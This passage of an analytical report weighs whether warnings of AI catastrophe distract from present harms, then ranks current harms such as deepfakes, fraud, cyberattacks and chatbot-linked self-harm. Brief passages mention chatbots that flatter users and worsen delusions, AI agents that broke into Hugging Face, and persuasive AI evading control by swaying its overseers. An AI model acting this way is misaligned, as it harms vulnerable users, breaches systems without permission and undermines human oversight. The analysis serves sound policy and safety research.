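They accept that investment soared. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing fear of AI, so the fear may not have caused the investment. More money for AI could also pay for work on present harms.

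On the second effect, they point out that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down dangers, as tobacco and energy companies did. Self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but companies would ask for it even without warnings of extinction, which, if anything, strengthen the case for binding rules.

They found little evidence that companies keep steering the conversation towards the future. When Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. Companies that frighten the public also invite regulation. These points are reasonable, but a company can apologise for a faulty product and still prefer to discuss superintelligence in Parliament.

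People who doubt that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms have their best legislative evidence in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. California has since passed a law on frontier AI, which weakens the example a little, but that law came after the deepfake laws and did not replace them.

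Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger of a technology can draw attention to its other dangers. They concede that some distraction is possible and conclude only that the argument is largely unsupported.

None of the four effects in their reconstruction is about which problems researchers study or which risks a government agency tests for. Catastrophic risks and present harms compete most directly for the same people in these decisions, so the argument could fail as they state it and still be right about research laboratories or government agencies.

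### Whether attention fell in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald for evidence that people kept paying attention to present harms. Grunewald, who works on AI governance and says he is closer to the people who fear extinction, noticed that both sides were asserting their view without checking it. He looked at what happened after the spring of 2023, when the Statement on AI Risk and other warnings made extinction a major news story.

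He began by pointing out that President Biden's order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most severe risks. Critics who focused on present harms, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

Grants to organisations that work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's previous grant to the league, in 2021, was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount almost quadrupled.

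Grunewald also used Google search data to estimate how interest in 14 topics, people and organisations changed as interest in existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. For most of them, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by the same amount.

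Searches for "AI ethics" also show a slight fall of 0.1 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.02). This is a faint sign of distraction, although total searches for both copyright and AI ethics rose. With 14 estimates, one result of this size could easily occur by chance.

Finally, he compared AI with environmentalism, where one might expect climate change to have distracted people from air pollution. Air pollution's share of all deaths has fallen over the past three decades, but it might have fallen faster without the attention to climate change, so the comparison is inconclusive.

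Grunewald's measures show that attention to present harms did not collapse in the months after the risk of extinction from AI became news. They cannot show how much attention those harms would have received without that news, because ChatGPT raised interest in almost everything related to AI. Foundations may also take more than a few months to change their priorities. Grunewald called each piece of evidence weak, and thought it would be better to argue about how large the risks are.

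### What researchers study

The most recent figures come from Silva, who used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Silva concludes that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics.

The rise does not show that ethics research shrank. The conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of ethics papers would have fallen only if ethics had lost about two-thirds of its share. The two ethics conferences that met in both years grew at least as fast as the rest, from 138 papers to 444. Researchers may have moved into safety from other parts of computer science or started their careers in safety.

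Silva's stronger evidence is about what safety researchers leave out. Direct harms to society come up in 78% of ethics papers but 11% of safety papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. The gap between 78% and 11% comes partly from the definitions. Each paper received one label, and the ethics label was for research on harms to people and groups, so a safety researcher who focused on those harms would probably have counted as an ethics researcher. But the definitions alone do not explain why so few safety papers mention race, since researchers studying dangerous models could still test whether safeguards work equally well for everyone.

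The same omission affects what companies test. Most AI companies' safety frameworks require the company to add protections when a model crosses a threshold for biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but they set no threshold for discrimination. Silva names two exceptions, Nvidia and Cohere. Nvidia's framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a review by an independent ethics committee. That suggests companies could add discrimination to their frameworks without dropping their thresholds for catastrophe.

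Commercial interest may explain more of the neglect of present harms than fear of extinction does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability produced by five leading AI companies and six American universities up to March 2025. Company researchers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Their interest in bias had declined, and only academics still studied it.

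Strauss and colleagues think companies have little reason to publicise problems that could hurt sales or bring regulation. A study of how a chatbot misleads patients, for example, could help someone sue its maker. Alignment research carries less of that risk and may improve the product.

But only 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as misinformation, persuasion and medical use, compared with 4% of the companies', so profit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a lack of data, because outsiders can rarely see how people use AI products. If they are right, a rule giving independent researchers access to that data would help research on present harms more than talking less about extinction would.

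*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that more than 80% of collaborations in 6,442 papers were within either safety or ethics. Researchers who seldom work together are less likely to draw each other away from a project, but they may still compete for the same grants and for politicians' time.

### Laws and summits

American legislators addressed present harms in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that members of Congress proposed 181 bills on AI that year, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14. Many of the new laws covered specific problems such as police use of AI, profiling and deepfakes in political advertising. ChatGPT probably caused much of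 this activity, so the figures cannot show whether legislators would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

International meetings fit the distraction hypothesis better. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the dangers described in them into 14 categories. They found plenty of research on discrimination, privacy, copyright, exploited workers and environmental damage, but argue that the Bletchley Park summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, a parallel effort by large democracies to agree on rules for AI, concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes. They say this has led to a "visibility gap" between documented harms and the risks that governments discuss.

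Their review is good evidence that the research existed, but they did not measure how the meetings divided their time. The Bletchley programme partly supports them. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, but thought national governments and existing international bodies would deal with these better. Swoboda and colleagues add that a climate summit likewise concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. This is a fair defence of a short meeting, provided the others do their part. It works less well for harms that cross borders. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues mention the global networks of workers who process training data, and no single country can easily protect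 those workers.

Catastrophe then lost its place at the top of the agenda. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called the 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and India hosted an AI Impact Summit in 2026. The names are weak evidence, but JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. If talk of catastrophe had been drawing attention away from present harms, they should have received more attention once that talk declined, but Vance wanted the attention to go to the AI industry.

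### The AI Safety Institute drops bias

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak founded to examine both kinds of risk, is the most direct test of the institutional version of the claim. In November 2023, the UK government named four early priorities for the institute's evaluations. One was societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and psychological effects. The government also suggested that the institute might develop ways to check training data for bias.

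On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding document.

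In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

Kyle addressed this complaint in his letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through work on the safe adoption of AI. A division of labour can work, but the institute had access to frontier models and specialists who knew how to examine them, and whoever took over its work on bias would need both. Birtwistle said it was unclear whether the government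 still had a plan.

The episode shows that an institution can stop working on a present harm, but it does not show that fear of extinction was the cause. Kyle made his announcement three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and Fortune (2025) noted that the two men sounded similar. Britain had also joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and mentioned bias together with freedom of speech, which suggests that he wanted to keep the institute out of a political argument. These explanations are more convincing than a sudden interest in extinction, since the new emphasis was on crime and national security.

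Much criminal misuse of AI is a present harm. The AI Security Institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would study the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* later listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Bias is not among them, but the institute's *Navigating the uncharted* describes work on fraud, emotional dependence on chatbots, overreliance on AI in critical decisions and instability in financial markets.

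The institute therefore kept many present harms in its remit but dropped bias, which critics such as Timnit Gebru consider central. A defender of the distraction hypothesis could still argue that bias never had a secure place in a body founded mainly out of fear of extreme risks, so ministers could remove it easily. That is plausible, and it suggests that work on discrimination needs a separate institution with its own access to models.

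The AI Security Institute's grants give a rough idea of how money is divided. By February 2026, its Alignment Project had £27 million in funding from the institute and its partners and had chosen 60 projects. *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million, for protecting infrastructure and social systems. Alignment received far more, but these totals don't show that it took money from anything else, and they exclude what other parts of government spend on discrimination.

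### Distraction in the other direction

Attention to present harms might also reduce attention to catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's distraction hypothesis does not cover this possibility, and the effect may not be the same in both directions.

Newsom's 2024 veto of a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes is a possible example. One reason he gave was that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones, which might be just as disruptive. He also worried about burdening California's AI companies and holding back innovation, so it is unclear how much the neglected harms affected his decision.

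Among researchers, open hostility is more common on the ethics side. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that 5.5% of ethics papers that refer to AI safety reject its framing outright, for example by arguing that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. The corresponding figure for safety papers that refer to AI ethics is 0.9%. This does not mean that safety researchers pay more attention to the other side's concerns, since a field can neglect a problem without arguing against it, as Silva's figures on race suggest.

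Some people who fear extinction also complain that campaigns about bias have made the word "safety" toxic to the Trump administration, so that officials stop listening before anyone mentions loss of control. If they are right, work on present harms has hindered work on catastrophe without competing with it for money. Britain's decision to remove "safety" from the institute's name fits the complaint, though Kyle gave other reasons.

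Officials' priorities are easier to document, at least at local level in the United States. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, and asked what AI would do between 2025 and 2050. Across both years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation. Officials also had large-scale dangers in mind, as 56% thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely.

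Respondents were less sure about the harm that critics of extinction talk emphasise most. When Hatz and colleagues asked what AI would do to bias and discrimination, 21% said they did not know and 28% gave a neutral answer. Even so, 52% supported bias audits for software used in employment decisions. Support was higher for stricter data privacy rules (80%) and for rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72%).

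The second round of the survey began three weeks before the Statement on AI Risk and ended three weeks after it. Hatz and colleagues found no significant change since 2022 in what officials expected AI to do, but support for government regulation rose, especially among Republicans. This is slight evidence that talk of catastrophe doesn't distract from present harms, since officials became keener to regulate AI without becoming less worried about surveillance or misinformation. But the results include no question about extinction, and many officials answered before the statement appeared. Local officials also deal more with policing and hiring than with frontier models, and 54% of those surveyed did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. National ministers, who can decide what an AI institute tests, may have different priorities.

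## Which AI harms are largest today

Anyone who wants governments to address present harms before future catastrophes still has to decide which present harms come first. Cloned voices, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and lost jobs hurt different people in different ways, and their ranking depends heavily on how harm is measured.

### Five measures of a harm

The obvious way to compare harms is to count the people affected, but this gives a stolen $100 the same weight as a wrongful month in prison. Weighting cases by severity corrects for that, although there is no agreed scale for comparing lost money, lost liberty and humiliation.

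Neither measure is much use without some confidence that AI caused the harm. Criminals committed fraud long before AI, so AI is responsible only for the harm beyond what would have occurred anyway. Suppose 100,000 people lose office jobs in a year. AI is responsible for 1,000 of those losses if it caused 1% of them, and for 40,000 if it caused 40%. The role of AI is much less in doubt when someone uses an app to make a fake nude picture, because few of the people who do this could have done it without AI.

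The trend also matters, because within seven years a harm that affects 1,000 people and doubles every year will overtake a stable harm that affects 100,000. And a government may achieve more by tackling a smaller harm it knows how to prevent than a larger one it doesn't.

The evidence varies in both amount and kind. Some of it comes from counting cases or losses, and some consists of allegations that a court has yet to decide. The rest is inference, for example from a laboratory experiment to the real world.

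### What incident databases can and cannot show

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review the submissions, many of which rely on journalists' work. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts the database's 2025 total at 362 incidents, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. The monitor found 435 in January 2026 alone, a record.

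Both databases essentially count press reports, so they miss harms that journalists don't report. They can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they have neither a full count of harms nor a figure to divide it by, such as the number of people who used a system. The AI Incident Database also leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The 55% rise in its count in 2025 could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from reporters.

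In a survey of businesses in the same Stanford publication, the share of organisations that reported any AI incident stayed at 8% from 2024 to 2025. But among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, so some of the growth in incidents is probably real.

The database's own staff warn against reading its entries as rates. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, including 25 cases of political manipulation and 12 of sexual deepfakes. Of the 25 political cases, 14 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had decided to search its local press. The counts therefore don't show that political manipulation is twice as common as sexual deepfakes. Nor are all the new entries recent incidents, since one concerns an arrest in 2021.

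A database entry may also represent one victim or thousands. A scam in which fraudsters asked a Florida couple to pay a vet's bill for their missing puppy counts once, and so does the reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users by Discord, a chat platform. Such databases show that a kind of failure happens and how it came about, which engineers need to know to prevent the next one, but they don't show which harm is largest.

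The most thorough official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries, and it makes no policy recommendations. This edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, so it leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. The omission of bias is therefore not evidence that discrimination has become rare.

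### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. In a country of 50 million adults, that would be 1.1 million people. The true figure could be higher, because many victims never find out, or lower, because a few careless answers can greatly inflate a survey's estimate of something rare. Most victims are women and girls.

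The best figures on harm to children come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed. Its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025 (*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026).

How fast AI-generated child sexual abuse material is growing depends on what is counted. The total number of images and videos rose by only 14% in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports to the charity that contained such material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. These figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third.

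That fall did not last. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) adds that some showed children under two.

AI-generated material is still a small share of reported abuse images. The charity dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse images of every kind in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so about one in 600 involved AI. But about 65% of the AI videos fell into the most serious category under British law, and offenders can train models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the survivors again.

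Children also report images of themselves. A British helpline received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which a child believed that someone had faked at least some of the images, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 2026 reports contained illegal material. A child cannot always know whether the person responsible used AI or ordinary editing software, so AI's role in these cases is partly inferred, whereas the charity's other figures measure it directly.

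Developers can make such images harder to produce by removing sexual material from training data, a method Bengio and colleagues consider increasingly effective. Removing it does not change models that people have already downloaded. Britain has also made it a crime to adapt an AI model to create child abuse material.

### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), on internet crime in the United States, was the first in its series to include a separate section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), victims made 22,364 complaints that involved AI and reported losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost to all internet crime. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Older people lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50.

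These figures cover only what victims noticed and reported. Someone fooled by a good imitation of a relative's voice may never learn that it was fake, and others are too embarrassed to complain. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for this. The federation puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied much the same multiplier to both. The AI estimate is therefore an inference about under-reporting in general and adds little about AI.

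None of these figures measures how much fraud AI has added. A self-employed father in Somerset reportedly lost £140,000 after a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a well-known consumer adviser, promoted a cryptocurrency scheme. Without the deepfake, he might have fallen for a faked newspaper article. There is also only one year of FBI data on AI, which is too little to establish a reliable trend.

Teaching people to spot fakes is unlikely to help much. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another experiment, warning labels raised the share of AI videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, so people still missed most of the videos. Banks can instead protect customers by delaying large payments to new accounts, which works whichever trick the fraudster used.

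### Cyberattacks

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026 and took a range of services offline as a precaution. On Saturday it confirmed a deliberate attack, calling it "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems". Several services were still offline that day, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). The department had found no evidence that the attackers obtained personal details, and its payments continued as normal.

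The damage known so far is disruption. This can be serious for benefit claimants, whose payments can be cut if they miss an appointment, but the department promised not to penalise anyone the attack had stopped from attending or updating their details.

AI's part in the attack is less certain. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attackers appeared to have used AI tools. International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the government has not said which tools or methods they used, and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Burnham has access to intelligence that the public does not, but until investigators publish their findings, AI's connection to this measured harm is only alleged.

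Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools, and the models plan the steps, examine the results and adjust the next attempt. Some attacks interrupted services or gave the attackers a foothold in a system.

The centre also found that the attackers were using old weaknesses and could do nothing that ordinary hackers could not, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Organisations can protect themselves by fixing faults they already know about. Many have put off those repairs for years, assuming that nobody would bother to attack them, which is no longer a safe assumption when attacks are cheap and persistent.

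In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in their operations, but could not tell whether it had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall. The centre's newer findings point towards more frequent attacks.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied that it caused his death. Between May and July 2026 the AI Incident Database added 11 cases in which chatbots allegedly contributed to self-harm, delusions, violence or other dangers to users. One involved the death of a web developer in Montreal. Almost everything known about individual cases comes from lawsuits and journalism, and it is harder to tell from transcripts what would have happened without a chatbot than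 what the chatbot wrote.

Bengio and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. With 700 million users, that is about 490,000 people a week. Another estimate is that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, which would be about a million people.

These figures measure how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. About 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, so any product with 700 million users will have many who are seriously ill. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness. In some studies, heavy users of companion apps, which imitate a friend or partner, are lonelier, but this may be because lonely people use the apps more. The apps reduced loneliness in other studies.

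There is better reason to suspect that chatbots make existing delusions worse, because models trained to please their users tend to agree with them. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but at an invented rate of one in 1,000 of the 490,000, it would affect 490 people a week. Unlike fraud victims, these people use the company's product directly. The company can change how its model responds to someone in distress, so at least some of this harm should be easy to prevent.

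### Wrongful decisions

Data on wrongful decisions are the poorest of all. Stanford HAI found that there are no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time. The AI Incident Database's latest batch contains only eight cases about public bodies, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions. In one of them, an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated in a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026.

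Victims often cannot complain because they do not know that software was involved. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was using a tool to scan letters from benefit claimants and pick out vulnerable people for faster help. According to an internal document, the letter-writers did "not need to know about their involvement". The tool may well do more good than harm, but if it overlooks someone in urgent need, that person will notice only a slow reply, and no journalist will report the error and no incident database will record it.

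An automated system can do harm on a large scale by applying one bad rule to everyone. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients before the government abandoned it. The scheme relied on a crude calculation and involved no machine learning, so it is not a measure of harm by AI.

Having a human official make the final decision, which is governments' usual answer, helps less than it should. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An official with 60 cases to finish by evening has a strong incentive to accept the system's suggestion.

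### Job losses

Economists disagree about whether AI has eliminated many jobs yet. Bengio and colleagues cite two national studies, of Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Other researchers found that after ChatGPT's release, employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI fell among younger workers but held steady or rose among older ones. In Britain, highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, particularly of junior staff.

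Both sets of findings can be right. Suppose that young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce and that AI eliminates a tenth of their jobs. Total employment would fall by only 0.2%, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations, even though those young people would have a harder time finding work.

Employment among young people has measurably fallen, but it is harder to establish that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Either could explain some of the decline.

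AI's effect on jobs is easier to measure in freelance work because clients can switch to AI quickly. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

All this evidence dates from before December 2025. The share of American workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30% to 46% in about half a year, and the systems have become much more capable since then. A finding that AI had little effect on employment in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the effect will be small in 2027. Governments also have few proven remedies, since studies of retraining programmes have had mixed results.

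### Influence campaigns

AI can change people's minds in experiments. The largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe had 76,977 participants, and conversations with AI models shifted opinions on political issues by up to about 12 percentage points. In another, AI-written arguments moved opinions by nine points and human-written ones by eight. Models trained with more computing power are more persuasive, by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase.

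Outside the laboratory, the effects are much harder to find. When AI companies investigated influence operations that had used their models, they found little evidence that many people had shared the material. One likely reason is that getting people to see propaganda has always been harder than writing it. Voters, unlike participants in an experiment, also hear from the other side.

That evidence also ends in 2025. Incidents recorded since then include the reported use of ChatGPT by China-linked accounts in covert campaigns about American AI policy, and invented stories about a data centre in Armenia. These incidents show that the attempts continue, but not how many people believed the content, so the harm to elections and public debate remains an inference.

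### Harris's four examples

In her London speech of November 2023, Kamala Harris gave four examples of harm from AI: an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes, a young father wrongly imprisoned, and people who cannot tell fact from fiction. Evidence since then is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

The elderly man's case resembles a lawsuit that began two weeks after the speech. The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, alleging that it had used an AI tool to cut short elderly people's nursing care. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have strong cases. The company denied that the tool decides who receives care. In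 February 2025 a judge let part of the lawsuit continue without ruling on whether the allegations were true. Nobody has measured how common the alleged harm is.

The woman's case now has the strongest support. Besides the survey of ten countries, Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that abusers use sexual deepfakes against their partners, most of whom are women. American prosecutors have also begun to charge people under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that made publishing such images a federal crime. The AI Incident Database lists two men accused under it.

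The database now has more cases like that of the young father Harris described, but there is still no rate for such arrests. Recent additions include Kimberlee Williams, whom police in Maryland allegedly arrested and detained in 2021 based on a facial recognition match, and Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman whom police reportedly arrested in 2024 after a false match. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many searches police run and how many arrests follow. Harris also blamed bias, but a single mistake cannot prove bias because that requires comparing error rates between groups.

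Her last example is half right. People are bad at recognising AI-generated text. In one study, participants took a model's text for a human's 77% of the time after five-minute conversations. But failing to notice that a machine wrote a sentence is different from believing a false one. Most online falsehood so far does not seem to need AI, since only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated.

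Harris did not mention the opposite mistake of dismissing something real as fake. In March 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, the chatbot Grok wrongly identified a genuine video of Israel's prime minister as a deepfake. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that some offenders now claim that real recordings of child abuse were made with AI. If courts start to believe them, deepfakes will also harm children who were never shown in one.

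### How the ranking changes

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could move many of them up or down a step.

| Harm | People affected | Severity | Confidence that AI caused it | Trend | Preventability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | High | High | High | Rising | Medium |
| Fraud and impersonation | Medium | Medium | Medium | Unclear | Medium |
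| Cyberattacks | Medium, potentially very high | Mostly low so far, potentially extreme | Medium | Rising | Medium |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Unknown | Extreme in the worst cases | Low | Unclear | High |
| Wrongful decisions | Unknown | High | Medium | Unclear | High |
| Job losses | Potentially the highest | Medium | Low | Probably rising | Low |
| Influence campaigns | Many exposed, few known to be persuaded | Low for most individuals | Low | Unclear | Low |

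Job losses might rank first by the number of people affected, since AI could eventually affect most office workers, but they rank near the bottom by severity. The most severe harms are the worst chatbot cases and child abuse. If harms are ranked by how fast they are getting worse, cyberattacks are a candidate for first place. A minister who wants quick results might start with chatbots and wrongful decisions, because a company or public body controls the system responsible and can change it.

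Sexual deepfakes rate highly on every measure except preventability, where they rate in the middle. They have the best claim to be the largest well-established harm from AI today. Job losses could be a larger harm if AI has caused even a modest part of the decline in junior hiring, but economists disagree about whether it has.

A ranking based only on available figures would be unfair to the victims of wrongful decisions, because nobody is responsible for counting people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit. By contrast, an FBI centre collects complaints about fraud, and analysts search for child abuse material. Filling two of the gaps in the table would cost little. Governments could require public bodies to record when software contributed to a decision and how often an appeal reversed it, and police forces could do the same for facial recognition.

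### Harms on both lists

Cyberattacks are the clearest case of a harm that is both present and potentially catastrophic. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions caused inconvenience, but if a similar attack stopped benefits and pensions for a month, millions of people would struggle to buy food. An attack on electricity or water supplies could kill people. The National Cyber Security Centre considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, though such an attack need not be catastrophic.

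Cyberattacks can have physical effects. Pylas reports that hackers recently targeted software used by supermarkets across Europe, and that British meat suppliers found their fridges had warmed up overnight. Pylas does not connect that attack to AI, but software that can find and exploit weaknesses cheaply could be used against refrigeration as easily as against a ministry's website.

Cyberattacks also connect misuse with loss of control. OpenAI's agents needed much the same skills to break into Hugging Face as a criminal would need to break into a bank. Better defences therefore help against criminals, hostile states and misbehaving AI systems, and people who disagree about the risk of extinction can support them for different reasons. But defenders need those skills too. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers make their models refuse every question about hacking, they will also hamper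 the people trying to fix the weaknesses.

Influence campaigns can be counted, more tentatively, as both a present harm and a potential source of catastrophe, because persuasive AI might help someone seize power or help an AI system evade control by persuading its overseers. Wrongful decisions also count as both when they are military. Fraud and sexual deepfakes do damage, but they are unlikely to cause mass death or bring down vital systems. A government that judged harms only by their catastrophic potential would therefore neglect the present harm with the strongest evidence.

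## How the public receives reassurance and alarm

In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak warned about the risks of AI but also said that people should not lose sleep over them. Most people who learned of the speech learned of it from the press, which disagreed about its message. Some outlets reported a terrifying warning, and others reported the reassurance. HuffPost UK, for example, led with the warning.

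A headline usually has room for one message, so when a speech has two, an editor has to choose. Sunak thought the danger was unlikely but was preparing for it, and readers who saw only his reassurance or only his warning would have missed part of that position. People can come away with opposite beliefs about the same speech, and the speaker can later cite whichever message proved more accurate.

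Editors treated Andy Burnham's remarks of November 2026 more uniformly. He told MPs that AI was not "all doom", but the Associated Press, The Straits Times and ITPro all put his warning in the headline. Burnham had not told anyone to stop worrying, so his disclaimer had little news value. A leader who wants people to hear both the reassurance and the warning probably has to put them in one sentence, for instance by saying that a catastrophe is unlikely this year and that the government is preparing because this may change.

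### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know.

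Common Dreams quotes Politico's own summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The summary is fair, but the largest of the three groups chose "moderate", which one person might take to mean a 2% chance and another 40%.

American party politics cannot explain all of this fear, because Public First also found it when it asked the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. The six-country poll had more than 2,000 respondents in each country and a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk. On average 12% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, so Americans were unusually likely to give the most extreme answer. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to the Romanian news channel Digi24, and 53% of Britons and Canadians would rather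 fall behind other countries than take risks with safety.
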